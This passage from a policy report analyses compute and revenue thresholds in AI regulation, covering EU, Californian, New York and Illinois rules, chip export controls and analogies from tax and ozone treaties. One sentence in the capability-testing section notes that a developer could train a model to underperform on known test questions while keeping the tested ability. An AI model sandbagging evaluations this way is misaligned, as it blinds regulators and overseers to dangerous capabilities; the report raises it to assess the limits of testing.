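6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With all the model's parameters active, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU threshold. However, developers mostly pursue efficiency gains to save money rather than to stay below a threshold. Using a less precise number format can also save money, but it does not lower the EU's count, which treats all operations equally regardless of precision.

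Building on someone else's model is the easiest way to get a strong model with a low compute count. A company can fine-tune a published model or use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Under the EU's rule, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, so that total understates the compute needed to create the smaller model. Once a suitable larger model exists, distillation can, in good conditions, reach a given performance with about a third of the usual compute.

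Fine-tuning can also take a model past the threshold without creating new duties for anyone. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁴ more. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the second company added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it does not become the provider. The first company's own total has not changed. On a plain reading, neither has to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to notice the model itself and designate it. This matters little after one modification, but several companies could build on the same model in turn.

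### Chips built to fit the export rules

Researchers have not documented a developer shrinking a training run to stay below a legal threshold. The closest evidence comes from chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a processing score of 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number) and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

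The restriction applied only to chips that reached the limits for both processing power and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. Within about a month it was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links between chips and the same processing power. It did the same with the more powerful H100 in 2023.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Position under the rules |
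|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Exempt until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Exempt until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Designed for the 2023 rules |

Slower links between chips matter when thousands of them work on one model, but engineers can reduce the effect by organising the work differently. DeepSeek trained V3, a leading model, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had altered to satisfy the rule.

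In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test, so a chip's processing score alone could bring it under the rules. It also added a test of processing power per unit of chip area, which covered smaller but dense chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below another threshold in the new rules, 2,400. This time the company had to give up a great deal of processing power. But the H20 can read from its memory faster than the H100, which helps it run trained models, and the 2023 rules did not limit memory speed. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, though it later began to grant licences.

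Nvidia's response was legal and public, and it shows how quickly a company can redesign a product around a threshold when a large market depends on it. How much a product loses in the redesign depends on the details of the rule. The 2022 rule let Nvidia keep almost everything its customers wanted, while the 2023 rule forced a real loss of performance.

A developer has less to gain from staying below a compute threshold than Nvidia had from keeping its chips below the US export limits. Nvidia would otherwise have lost most of its sales of advanced chips in China, whereas a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations can still sell it after meeting the extra obligations. An agreement that banned training above a limit would give developers a stronger incentive to stay below it, closer to Nvidia's.

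### Ordinary reasons for a smaller run

A fall in training compute does not by itself show that a developer is responding to a rule. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February. OpenAI had not published the training compute for either model. Epoch did not attribute the fall to regulation.

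Epoch attributed the fall to new methods that had made the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on hard problems, unusually productive. OpenAI could get a better model sooner by starting from a smaller model and spending more on those stages. Epoch expected the fall to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually run out of easy gains there and would have more chips for its next model.

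The dates and sizes support this reading. GPT-4 was already over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in 2023, and GPT-5 almost certainly was too, so the smaller run would not have freed OpenAI from any EU duties. California's act had not yet become law when GPT-5 came out.

To show that developers are responding to the threshold, a researcher would need to find models clustered just below 10²⁶ operations. This will be difficult for some years because few developers train models that large, most keep their figures private, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even a real cluster might reflect the number of chips in a typical data centre rather than an effort to stay below the threshold.

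### A developer just above 10²⁶

Take a new company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would have extra duties above 10²⁶. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs 2 dollars an hour to rent:

planned run = 83.3 million chip-hours = 166.7 million dollars

run at the threshold = 69.4 million chip-hours = 138.9 million dollars

saving on chips = 27.8 million dollars

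The smaller model will also earn less. To estimate how much less, assume that each 1 per cent increase in compute adds the same amount of revenue, and that the company had already chosen the most profitable size. At that size, 1 per cent more compute would cost about 1.67 million dollars and bring in the same amount. The loss from stopping at the threshold is then

lost revenue = 166.7 × ln(1.2) = 30.4 million dollars

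lost profit = 30.4 − 27.8 = 2.6 million dollars

The company scales down its run if the extra duties would cost it more than 2.6 million dollars, which is less than 2 per cent of its spending on chips. The amount is small because the last part of the run was barely worth paying for. In the earlier threshold model, every unit of reduction cost the same, but here the first units cost almost nothing and each later one costs more.

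| Planned run (FLOP) | Saving on chips ($m) | Lost revenue ($m) | Scale down if duties cost more than ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 28 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 69 | 84 | 15 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 139 | 193 | 54 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 556 | 1,118 | 562 |

If the duties cost 10 million dollars, companies planning training runs of up to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations would stop at the threshold. If they cost 1 million, only companies planning runs below about 1.12 × 10²⁶ would. California's reporting duties probably cost closer to 1 million for a company that already tests its models, though delaying a release could cost far more than the paperwork.

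A leading developer would be less likely than this company to scale down to stay under the threshold. It has probably already hired compliance staff for an earlier model, so complying for another costs little. It may also lose many customers if its model is even slightly worse than a rival's. In the economic model, revenue rises smoothly with compute, which would be wrong in a market where most buyers want the best product. The companies most likely to scale down are those approaching the threshold for the first time, and their AI models would be nearly as capable as they had planned.

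### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests would remove much of the incentive for developers to keep their compute figures below a threshold. A regulator could apply the heavier duties to any model that gives substantial help with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon, however little compute went into it. The developer might then remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, which is what the regulator wants.

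But a developer can also influence test results, for example by training a model to do badly on known questions without removing the ability they test. Testers may also miss an ability that appears only when someone gives the model better tools or more time. And the results are still available only after training.

Tests therefore work better as a second stage than as a replacement for compute thresholds. Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify planned runs early, then use tests to determine which of the resulting models need continuing duties. For smaller models, regulators could run a cheap screening test and investigate only those that score unexpectedly well. This would catch some distilled models that a compute threshold would miss.

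The EU already has most of these parts, but its rules on how the Commission designates a model with systemic risk are not ready. The Commission gave them lower priority in February 2026, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It can still designate a model using the general criteria in the Act, but without these rules, developers of efficient models will find it harder to predict whether it will do so.

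The EU also measures capability against "the most advanced models", and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. As the leading models improve, an older one could leave the class with heavier obligations while remaining as dangerous as before. That might be reasonable if defences have also improved. But a moving standard would be a poor fit for an agreement on catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help somebody make a weapon can still do so after a better one appears.

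### Adding up related work

Aggregation rules stop a developer from staying under a compute threshold by splitting one large project into several small ones. The EU treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run begins, before or after release, as work on the same model, so calling an update a new version does not reset the compute count. A developer that merges several models must add up the compute used to train all of them.

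Distillation is the biggest omission. One option is to add a share of the teacher's compute to the student's, but nobody knows what share would be right. Adding all of it would put a small translation program distilled from a very large model in the heavier class. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 took another approach, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of compute. That exempts hobbyists, but the cost of compute keeps falling, so the rule would need regular updates.

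Regulating the teacher model directly would be more effective. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to models used internally when they are essential to a product or service for others. A teacher model kept only for research might still fall outside the Act. An agreement about dangerous training would have to cover models from training onward, whether or not anyone sells them, as several of the draft treaties do.

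When several companies modify a model in turn, the rule could add together all the training since the last assessed version. Each company would have to pass on its total with the model. This is workable between firms with contracts, but much less so for public downloads, where a modifier may not know who worked on the model before. An agreement would also need one counting method for all its parties. If some parties included private training data and others did not, the invented model above would be over the limit in one country and under it in another.

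### Keeping the number up to date

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips improve and companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030, which would use 2,000 times as much compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. A rule meant for a handful of companies would then cover many ordinary products.

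The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

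Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. It should rise if the aim is to supervise only the few most advanced developers, but fall if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, because that capability takes less computation every year. California's act requires a state department to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year from 2027, but the department cannot determine which way to move the threshold unless legislators say which aim they have.

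Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a fairly steady number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year. Most developers would have little influence over this threshold, since only the leader can move it. They could still train smaller models to stay below it, but they couldn't be sure where it would be by the time they finished. The leader would also have to disclose the size of its largest run, which it may regard as a trade secret.

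A treaty could use a moving threshold to determine who must submit to regular audits, and a second, lower limit to protect against a known dangerous capability. Officials would revise the lower limit when tests showed that smaller models had become dangerous. If developers know that a limit will tighten next year and that existing models will be exempt, they have a reason to rush to finish models before the change. The EU gave models already on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply, but did not exempt them permanently.

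## Revenue thresholds and how companies could respond

A compute threshold treats a start-up that has spent most of its money on one training run the same as a company with billions of dollars in sales. Three American states therefore also consider revenue. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose basic duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

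### Why the laws test the company too

California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws. They added that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. The revenue test therefore reflects a view about which companies can afford to comply and does not measure how dangerous their models are.

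The 500 million threshold resulted from bargaining. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100 million, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the increase among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The 2025 version of New York's frontier AI law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. Amendments in 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have met the old test but does not meet the new one.

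The table shows how the duties divide. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois entries follow the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Which developers above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All |
| Report serious safety incidents | All |
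| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Revenue above $500 million |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Revenue above $500 million |
| Report to the state on risks from models used internally | Revenue above $500 million |
| Name major owners and share the regulator's costs | Revenue above $500 million, in New York and Illinois |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | Revenue above $500 million, in Illinois |

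The classes also differ in the penalties they face. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clauses set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

### What California's experts advised

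The experts who advised California before it passed SB 53 were wary of thresholds based on the company as a whole. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they compare four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), what the model can do, and how widely people use it.

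They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for AI. A small company can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek did, and a company-wide threshold can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. But they accept a revenue or headcount test when the aim is to protect start-ups, because they think a threshold should match its purpose.

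SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying the compute test first. A supermarket chain with 50 billion dollars in sales has no duties under the act unless it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. The first problem remains, since a small company with a dangerous model gets the lighter duties at most. (DeepSeek's V3 used so little compute that it would have fallen below both thresholds.)

Bommasani and colleagues also ask when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue does well on timing, because a company knows in January whether last year's sales put it in the heavier class. Accountants also have established rules for measuring revenue. It is harder for outsiders to check, because many AI developers are private companies that do not publish accounts.

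Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, employers decided for themselves whether they were covered. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. Some of the others may not have been required to post one, but an outsider could not tell which.

California's Department of Technology must consider all three questions in its yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions. It must also consider whether the class with heavier obligations covers "well-resourced" developers, a term that describes a company's funding better than its sales.

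### Whose revenue counts, and for which year

All three states combine a developer's gross revenue for the preceding calendar year with that of its affiliates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Illinois act kept this test. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. The test is not limited to revenue from AI products, so a parent company's sales of shoes or advertising also count.

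The acts do not set a percentage of shares that amounts to control. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, warns that affiliates could include major investors. Suppose a technology company with 100 billion dollars in revenue owns 40 per cent of a laboratory with 300 million. If that stake amounts to control, the combined revenue is 100.3 billion dollars. If not, only the laboratory's 300 million counts. The answer may depend on undisclosed board seats and veto rights.

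New York and Illinois require private developers already in the heavier class to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. This list would help officials decide such cases, but a company that believes it has no affiliates and falls below $500 million in revenue will not file one.

The choice of year creates a grace period that nobody may have intended. Take a developer that earns 20 million dollars in January and grows by 10 per cent a month:

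first year = 20 × (1.1¹² − 1)/0.1 = 428 million dollars

second year = 428 × 1.1¹² = 1,342 million dollars

The company's first-year sales keep it in the lighter class until January of the third year, although it earns well over a billion dollars by December of the second year. In the meantime, it could release several frontier models with only the basic duties.

### How a company could stay below

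The affiliate rule works well against the simplest response, putting the AI laboratory in a separate company. A retailer with 2 billion dollars in sales gains nothing by moving its researchers into a subsidiary with no sales, because the group's total is still 2 billion.

Companies might avoid the obligations more easily by splitting the training than by splitting the sales. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a sister company fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²⁵ more. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ probably makes it a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used, and its affiliate rule combines only revenue. On a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer, however much the group earns. A court might reject such an artificial arrangement. New York and Illinois are better protected because they define a "person"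 to include a group "acting in concert".

Licensing is harder to prevent. Suppose an independent distributor sells access to a developer's model for 1.2 billion dollars a year and pays the developer 450 million for the licence. The developer's revenue is 450 million, so it stays in the lighter class, though it would have had revenue of 1.2 billion if it had sold the same product itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's act does not cover companies that only license or deploy other people's models, so the distributor is not a frontier developer. The affiliate rule does not help here, because it applies only if one company controls the other.

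Few developers would hand their customers to a distributor just to avoid publishing a safety plan. But many already sell through cloud companies for ordinary commercial reasons, so some could stay below the threshold without trying.

A company can also move income between years. If it expects 510 million dollars in sales, it might start 15 million dollars of contracts in January instead of December. Sending the invoices late would probably not be enough, since accountants usually record revenue when a company provides the service. However, the acts do not define "gross revenues". The delay keeps the company in the lighter class for one more year but adds 15 million dollars to the next year's total, so it is of little use to a company growing by 50 percent a year.

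The largest gap in a revenue threshold exists even if no company tries to avoid it. Money from investors is not revenue, so a research company can raise billions of dollars and still fall below the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about 3 billion dollars within a year without selling a product. At the rental prices used earlier, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 139 million dollars, so that sum would pay for about twenty such runs. It is not publicly known whether the company has trained a model that large.

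The revenue test also treats donations oddly. American accounting rules normally count gifts to a charity as revenue, but not money that investors pay for shares. A charity that received 600 million dollars in gifts could therefore be in the heavier class, while a start-up that raised the same amount from investors would not. A large private university could pass 500 million dollars from tuition and research grants alone. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities, but California does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

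| Response | Does the affiliate rule stop it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Move the laboratory into a subsidiary | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| Split training between sister companies | Not clearly, in California | Adding up affiliates' compute |
| License the model to a distributor | Only if one controls the other | Counting what final customers pay |
| Postpone income | No | Looking at several years |
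| Rely on investors instead of sales | Only if an investor has control and large revenue | Counting spending as well |

### What firms do at other thresholds

Economists have studied similar responses, mostly among much smaller firms. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many more reported 49 employees than 50.

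The economists built a model in which better managers run larger firms, so without the laws the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increased. The excess of firms with 49 workers and the gap just above that size therefore show how much firms will give up to avoid the laws. The economists estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and cost the whole economy 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages were slow to adjust, or 1.3 per cent if they could fall freely.

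The estimates of those losses assume that firms really stay small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcounts that firms declare on their tax returns with counts based on payroll records. The cluster of firms at 49 employees was much weaker in the payroll records. Some of the difference may come from how each source counts part-time staff, but much of the clustering in the tax returns seems to have been misreporting. If so, the economic loss was smaller than the 2016 estimate, and the laws failed to reach many firms they should have covered.

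British value added tax (VAT) is a closer comparison because it has a revenue threshold. A business must register once its taxable sales over twelve months exceed 90,000 pounds. A hairdresser who registers at that level and keeps the same prices owes up to a sixth of her sales, or 15,000 pounds, minus the VAT on what she buys. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) linked VAT and company tax records from 2004 to 2014, when the threshold was lower, and found a clear cluster of firms just below it.

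They also found that almost half of the firms below the threshold had registered voluntarily. A registered firm can reclaim tax on its purchases, and its business customers can reclaim the tax it charges them. Bunching was more common among firms that sold to consumers, bought few supplies and faced strong competition. An AI developer that sells to banks or hospitals might likewise accept the heavier duties before it has to, because its customers want evidence that the model is safe. A developer that sells a cheap app to the public has less reason to do so.

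An American audit rule is closer in content to the Illinois one. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States required audits of listed companies' internal controls, but repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared these exempt companies with similar ones that had to comply. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news, all of which can hold down the value of a company's shares.

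These studies are good evidence that firms respond to thresholds, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many AI developers would. VAT can take a sixth of a hairdresser's sales, while the heavier AI duties would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer at the threshold if they cost 5 million dollars a year. A developer of that size also has investors and probably auditors, who make it harder to hide sales. The French results suggest that regulators should worry at least as much about false or selective figures as about companies that choose not to grow.

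### The global minimum tax

The nearest international model is the global minimum tax, which aims to make large multinational groups pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate. It covers groups whose consolidated revenue reached 750 million euros in at least two of the previous four financial years. Consolidated accounts combine a parent company with the companies it controls, so using them has much the same effect as the affiliate rule. Special provisions for mergers and splits stop a group from resetting its revenue history by reorganising.

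The two-in-four rule makes it harder to gain from moving revenue between years. If a company arranges for its sales to fall just below the threshold every other year, it leaves the heavier class under the American AI laws for the year after each dip. The two-in-four rule always covers that company, because its sales are above the threshold in two of any four years.

Since 2020 France has gone further, applying most of its headcount rules only after a firm has been above the threshold for five calendar years in a row. The disadvantage of this approach is delay. The table shows how each rule, with a threshold of 500 million dollars, would apply to an AI developer whose sales are 300 million dollars in the first year and double every year.

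| Rule | Heavier duties begin | Sales in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year above the threshold (American AI laws) | Year 3 | $1.2 billion |
| Two of the previous four years (minimum tax) | Year 4 | $2.4 billion |
| Five years in a row (France) | Year 7 | $19.2 billion |

A one-year delay may not matter much for a tax, but AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. An AI agreement could set different rules for entering and leaving the class with heavier obligations, much as the UN does for its category of least developed countries. A company would enter the class after one year above the threshold and leave only after three years below it.

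The tax also shows that countries can agree on one threshold and still treat companies differently. The United States, where many of the largest companies are based, objected to other countries taxing its companies under the rules. In January 2026 the more than 140 countries and territories in the negotiating group agreed to exempt American-headquartered groups from two of the main charges, starting that year. The threshold stayed at 750 million euros, and those groups can still face minimum taxes that a country levies on profits earned within its own borders. The United States could ask for similar treatment in an AI agreement, since many of the leading developers are also American.

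### Which developers are near the threshold

The leading AI companies are much too large to stay below the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a figure about 140 times the threshold. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or 130 times the threshold. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and both figures project recent sales over a whole year, whereas the state laws count actual sales in the last calendar year. But even if both figures were ten times too high, each company's revenue would still be more than ten times the threshold.

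The incentive therefore falls on developers with sales of roughly half a billion dollars. The threshold model used earlier gives the range of sales in which a company gains by staying below. Suppose the duties cost 5 million dollars a year. Turning away a customer loses 50 cents of profit per dollar of sales, while postponing a sale costs 1 cent:

turning customers away: 5/0.50 = 10 million dollars

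postponing sales: 5/0.01 = 500 million dollars

Only a company with sales between 500 and 510 million would turn customers away. In theory, a company with sales of up to a billion would postpone some of those sales, though no company could really put off half its sales for a year.

A fast-growing start-up has a further reason not to keep its sales below a threshold. If investors value it at twenty times its annual sales, giving up 10 million dollars in sales could lower its value by 200 million, far more than the 5 million it might save in compliance costs. Companies with steady sales, or with private owners who do not plan to sell the company, are more likely to limit their sales.

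This matters only if a company also trains a very large model. For a company with yearly revenue of 500 million, the chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost 28 per cent of that revenue, before any spending on staff. Most developers in this position probably get much of their money from investors. The revenue test therefore gives lighter terms to some companies that could easily afford the heavier ones.

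### Revenue as an international test

An agreement that named a sum in dollars would treat the same company differently as currencies moved. The yen averaged about 110 to the dollar in 2021 and about 151 in 2024:

500 million dollars in 2021 = 55 billion yen

500 million dollars in 2024 = 75.5 billion yen

A Japanese developer with steady sales of 65 billion yen would have been above the threshold in the first year and below it in the second. The minimum tax reduces this uncertainty by using the average exchange rate for the previous December, so companies know the threshold before the year begins, though it still changes from year to year. Negotiators could instead fix the threshold in each national currency for five years at a time, but it would then jump more when they revised it.

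Low revenue is also a poor indicator of a developer's technical position. Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (43 million dollars) for 2024 when it prepared to list in Hong Kong. Even with ten times that revenue, it would have stayed in the lighter class under an American-style test. Chinese developers that earn less per customer than their American rivals would benefit from such a test, and the US government would probably object.

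Laboratories that governments fund directly may have no sales. New York and Illinois define a "person" as a nongovernmental body, which excludes government laboratories. The minimum tax also excludes government bodies, which makes sense because a state has little reason to tax itself. But in an agreement about dangerous AI, the same exclusion could leave out a military laboratory with more computing power than most companies.

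State-owned companies raise the opposite problem. If common ownership by a government makes companies affiliates, a ten-person AI laboratory belongs to the same group as the national oil company and is always above the threshold. If common ownership doesn't make them affiliates, a government can split one project across several companies to keep each below the threshold. An agreement could count only the bodies that fund or take part in the AI work, but someone would have to identify them.

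Accountants can also honestly disagree about a developer's revenue. Suppose customers pay a cloud company 600 million dollars for access to a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps a fifth. The developer may record sales of 600 million or 480 million dollars, depending on whether its accountants treat the cloud company as its agent or as its customer. An agreement would have to choose one method and require audited accounts from any developer above the compute threshold, including those that claim to be small.

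Negotiators could apply the heavier duties to any developer that exceeds a limit on either revenue or spending on computing power, which would cover laboratories funded by investors or states. An inspector could check the developer's reported spending against invoices from chip sellers and cloud companies. The spending limit would have to be well above the 100 million dollars that New York first chose, because a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than that, so the lower limit would put every frontier developer in the heavier class. A limit of 500 million dollars a year would spare a start-up that trained two or three such models but would cover a laboratory that spent billions without selling anything.

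## Whether exempt countries would attract AI developers

A developer could get lighter duties by training in an exempt country, without shrinking its model or delaying its sales. Most countries likely to qualify for an exemption host no frontier training today, but a foreign company can build a data centre there or rent space in one. Its decision would depend on how much the exemption saved and whether its existing duties still applied abroad.

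### How chemical production moved

In 1986 nine Article 5 parties and thirteen other parties had CFC factories. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) estimates that plants in developed countries made about 95 per cent of the world's output. World output was roughly 1.1 million tonnes, so the Article 5 parties made about 55,000. By 1999 China and India alone made around 67,000 tonnes, while developed countries had closed nearly all their production. The Article 5 share rose sharply, mostly because output elsewhere fell by about a million tonnes, while Article 5 output grew by only tens of thousands.

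The shift was even larger for HCFCs. By 2015 China made an estimated 92 per cent of the HCFCs produced in Article 5 parties, and Mexico, India, Argentina, North Korea and Venezuela made the rest.

Seidel and colleagues attribute part of the CFC shift to the grace period, which let use grow in Article 5 parties while it fell elsewhere. They also credit China's cheap raw materials, low energy prices and skilled chemical industry, but do not estimate how much each cause contributed. Well over a hundred countries had the same delay, yet one of them ended up with almost all the HCFC production, which suggests that the delay by itself did not attract factories.

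HFC-134a, a refrigerant that replaced CFCs, provides a better test. The treaty set no limits on HFCs for anyone until 2016, so Article 5 parties had no exemption to offer. The first commercial plants opened in 1990 and the early ones were in developed countries, yet by 2015 about half of production took place in Article 5 parties, mainly China. Cheap inputs and growing demand were evidently enough to move it. (The comparison isn't perfect. The CFC delay may have helped China keep the chemical companies that later made HFCs, and 17 million dollars from the Multilateral Fund went into a Chinese HFC-134a plant.)

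The exemption most likely let existing factories keep growing, with costs determining which exempt country's industry grew most. There is less evidence that foreign companies moved in to escape the rules. When Indian producers asked to license a foreign company's HFC process, they could pay a very high fee, accept a minority stake in a joint venture or agree to limits on their exports. The Fund also considered foreign ownership and exports to developed countries when calculating compensation for closing CFC plants, which made it less attractive for companies to build a plant abroad and wait for a grant.

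### Exports of gas and exports of goods

The parties had tied the delay to "basic domestic needs" to try to stop factories from using it to expand for export, but they put no number on that limit. The importing countries' own limits probably did more to restrain trade in the chemicals themselves. Because the treaty counts imports as consumption, a developed country that bought Chinese CFCs after 1996 would, with few exceptions, have broken its limit.

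Finished goods were easier to export. Gas inside an air conditioner counts toward the allowance of the country where the factory filled it, so another country can import the machine without using its own. Seidel and colleagues write that Article 5 parties also produce the newest refrigerants partly because they have grown as manufacturers for world markets. With exports on that scale, the "basic domestic needs" condition cannot have restrained trade in finished goods much.

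Some developed countries dealt with this by banning the products. Seidel and colleagues expected many Article 5 manufacturers to give up HFCs well before their own deadlines, because they would otherwise lose customers abroad.

A developer can train an AI model in one country and sell it in another that would not have allowed the training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States tried to control where the world's most powerful AI chips could go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that regulates exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes three groups of countries:

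| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country |
| Restricted | China, Russia, Iran and other states under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Almost none |

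The groups reflected how far the US government trusted each country to keep chips away from China. Rich allies faced the lightest restrictions and poor countries mostly faced caps, which is the reverse of Article 5.

Mayer Brown (2025) gives the cap for each country in the middle group as 790 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which adds up the chips' processing scores. An H100 scores about 15,800:

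790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The chips allowed under the cap would have cost about 1.25 billion dollars, by CSIS's estimate. The cap covered the whole period to the end of 2027 and was the same size for every country, so India could buy no more chips than Switzerland, despite having about 160 times as many people. A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. CSIS objects that the cap would shrink to about 13,200 chips if a country bought Nvidia's newer GB300s. Those chips would provide the same total computing power, but the country's share of the world total would shrink.

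Small orders did not count towards the cap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit for such orders at 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

Large companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for one approval to build data centres in most of the world. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out the conditions. An approved company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For an American company with a million chips:

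in the United States: at least 500,000

in the United States and allied countries together: at least 750,000

in all other countries together: at most 250,000

in any one of those countries: at most 70,000

The company would have needed at least four host countries to use its full 250,000 chips. Its chips would not have counted against a host's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. One foreign company could therefore have installed 70,000 chips in a country whose other buyers shared 50,000. Local companies could seek their own approval for up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, but four US government departments had to review each application.

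According to CSIS, the caps were meant to keep the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet 50,000 H100s working together, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The caps would have worked only if each country divided its chips among many users or if the frontier advanced quickly.

### Objections, withdrawal and replacement

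Malaysia had perhaps the most to lose. CSIS cites projections that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The American company Oracle had planned to invest 6.5 billion dollars there, which would probably have put the company over the 7 per cent limit. CSIS also thought the middle group might build an alternative to American technology or move closer to China. It drew a sharp distinction between telling countries they were unlikely to lead in AI and forbidding them to try.

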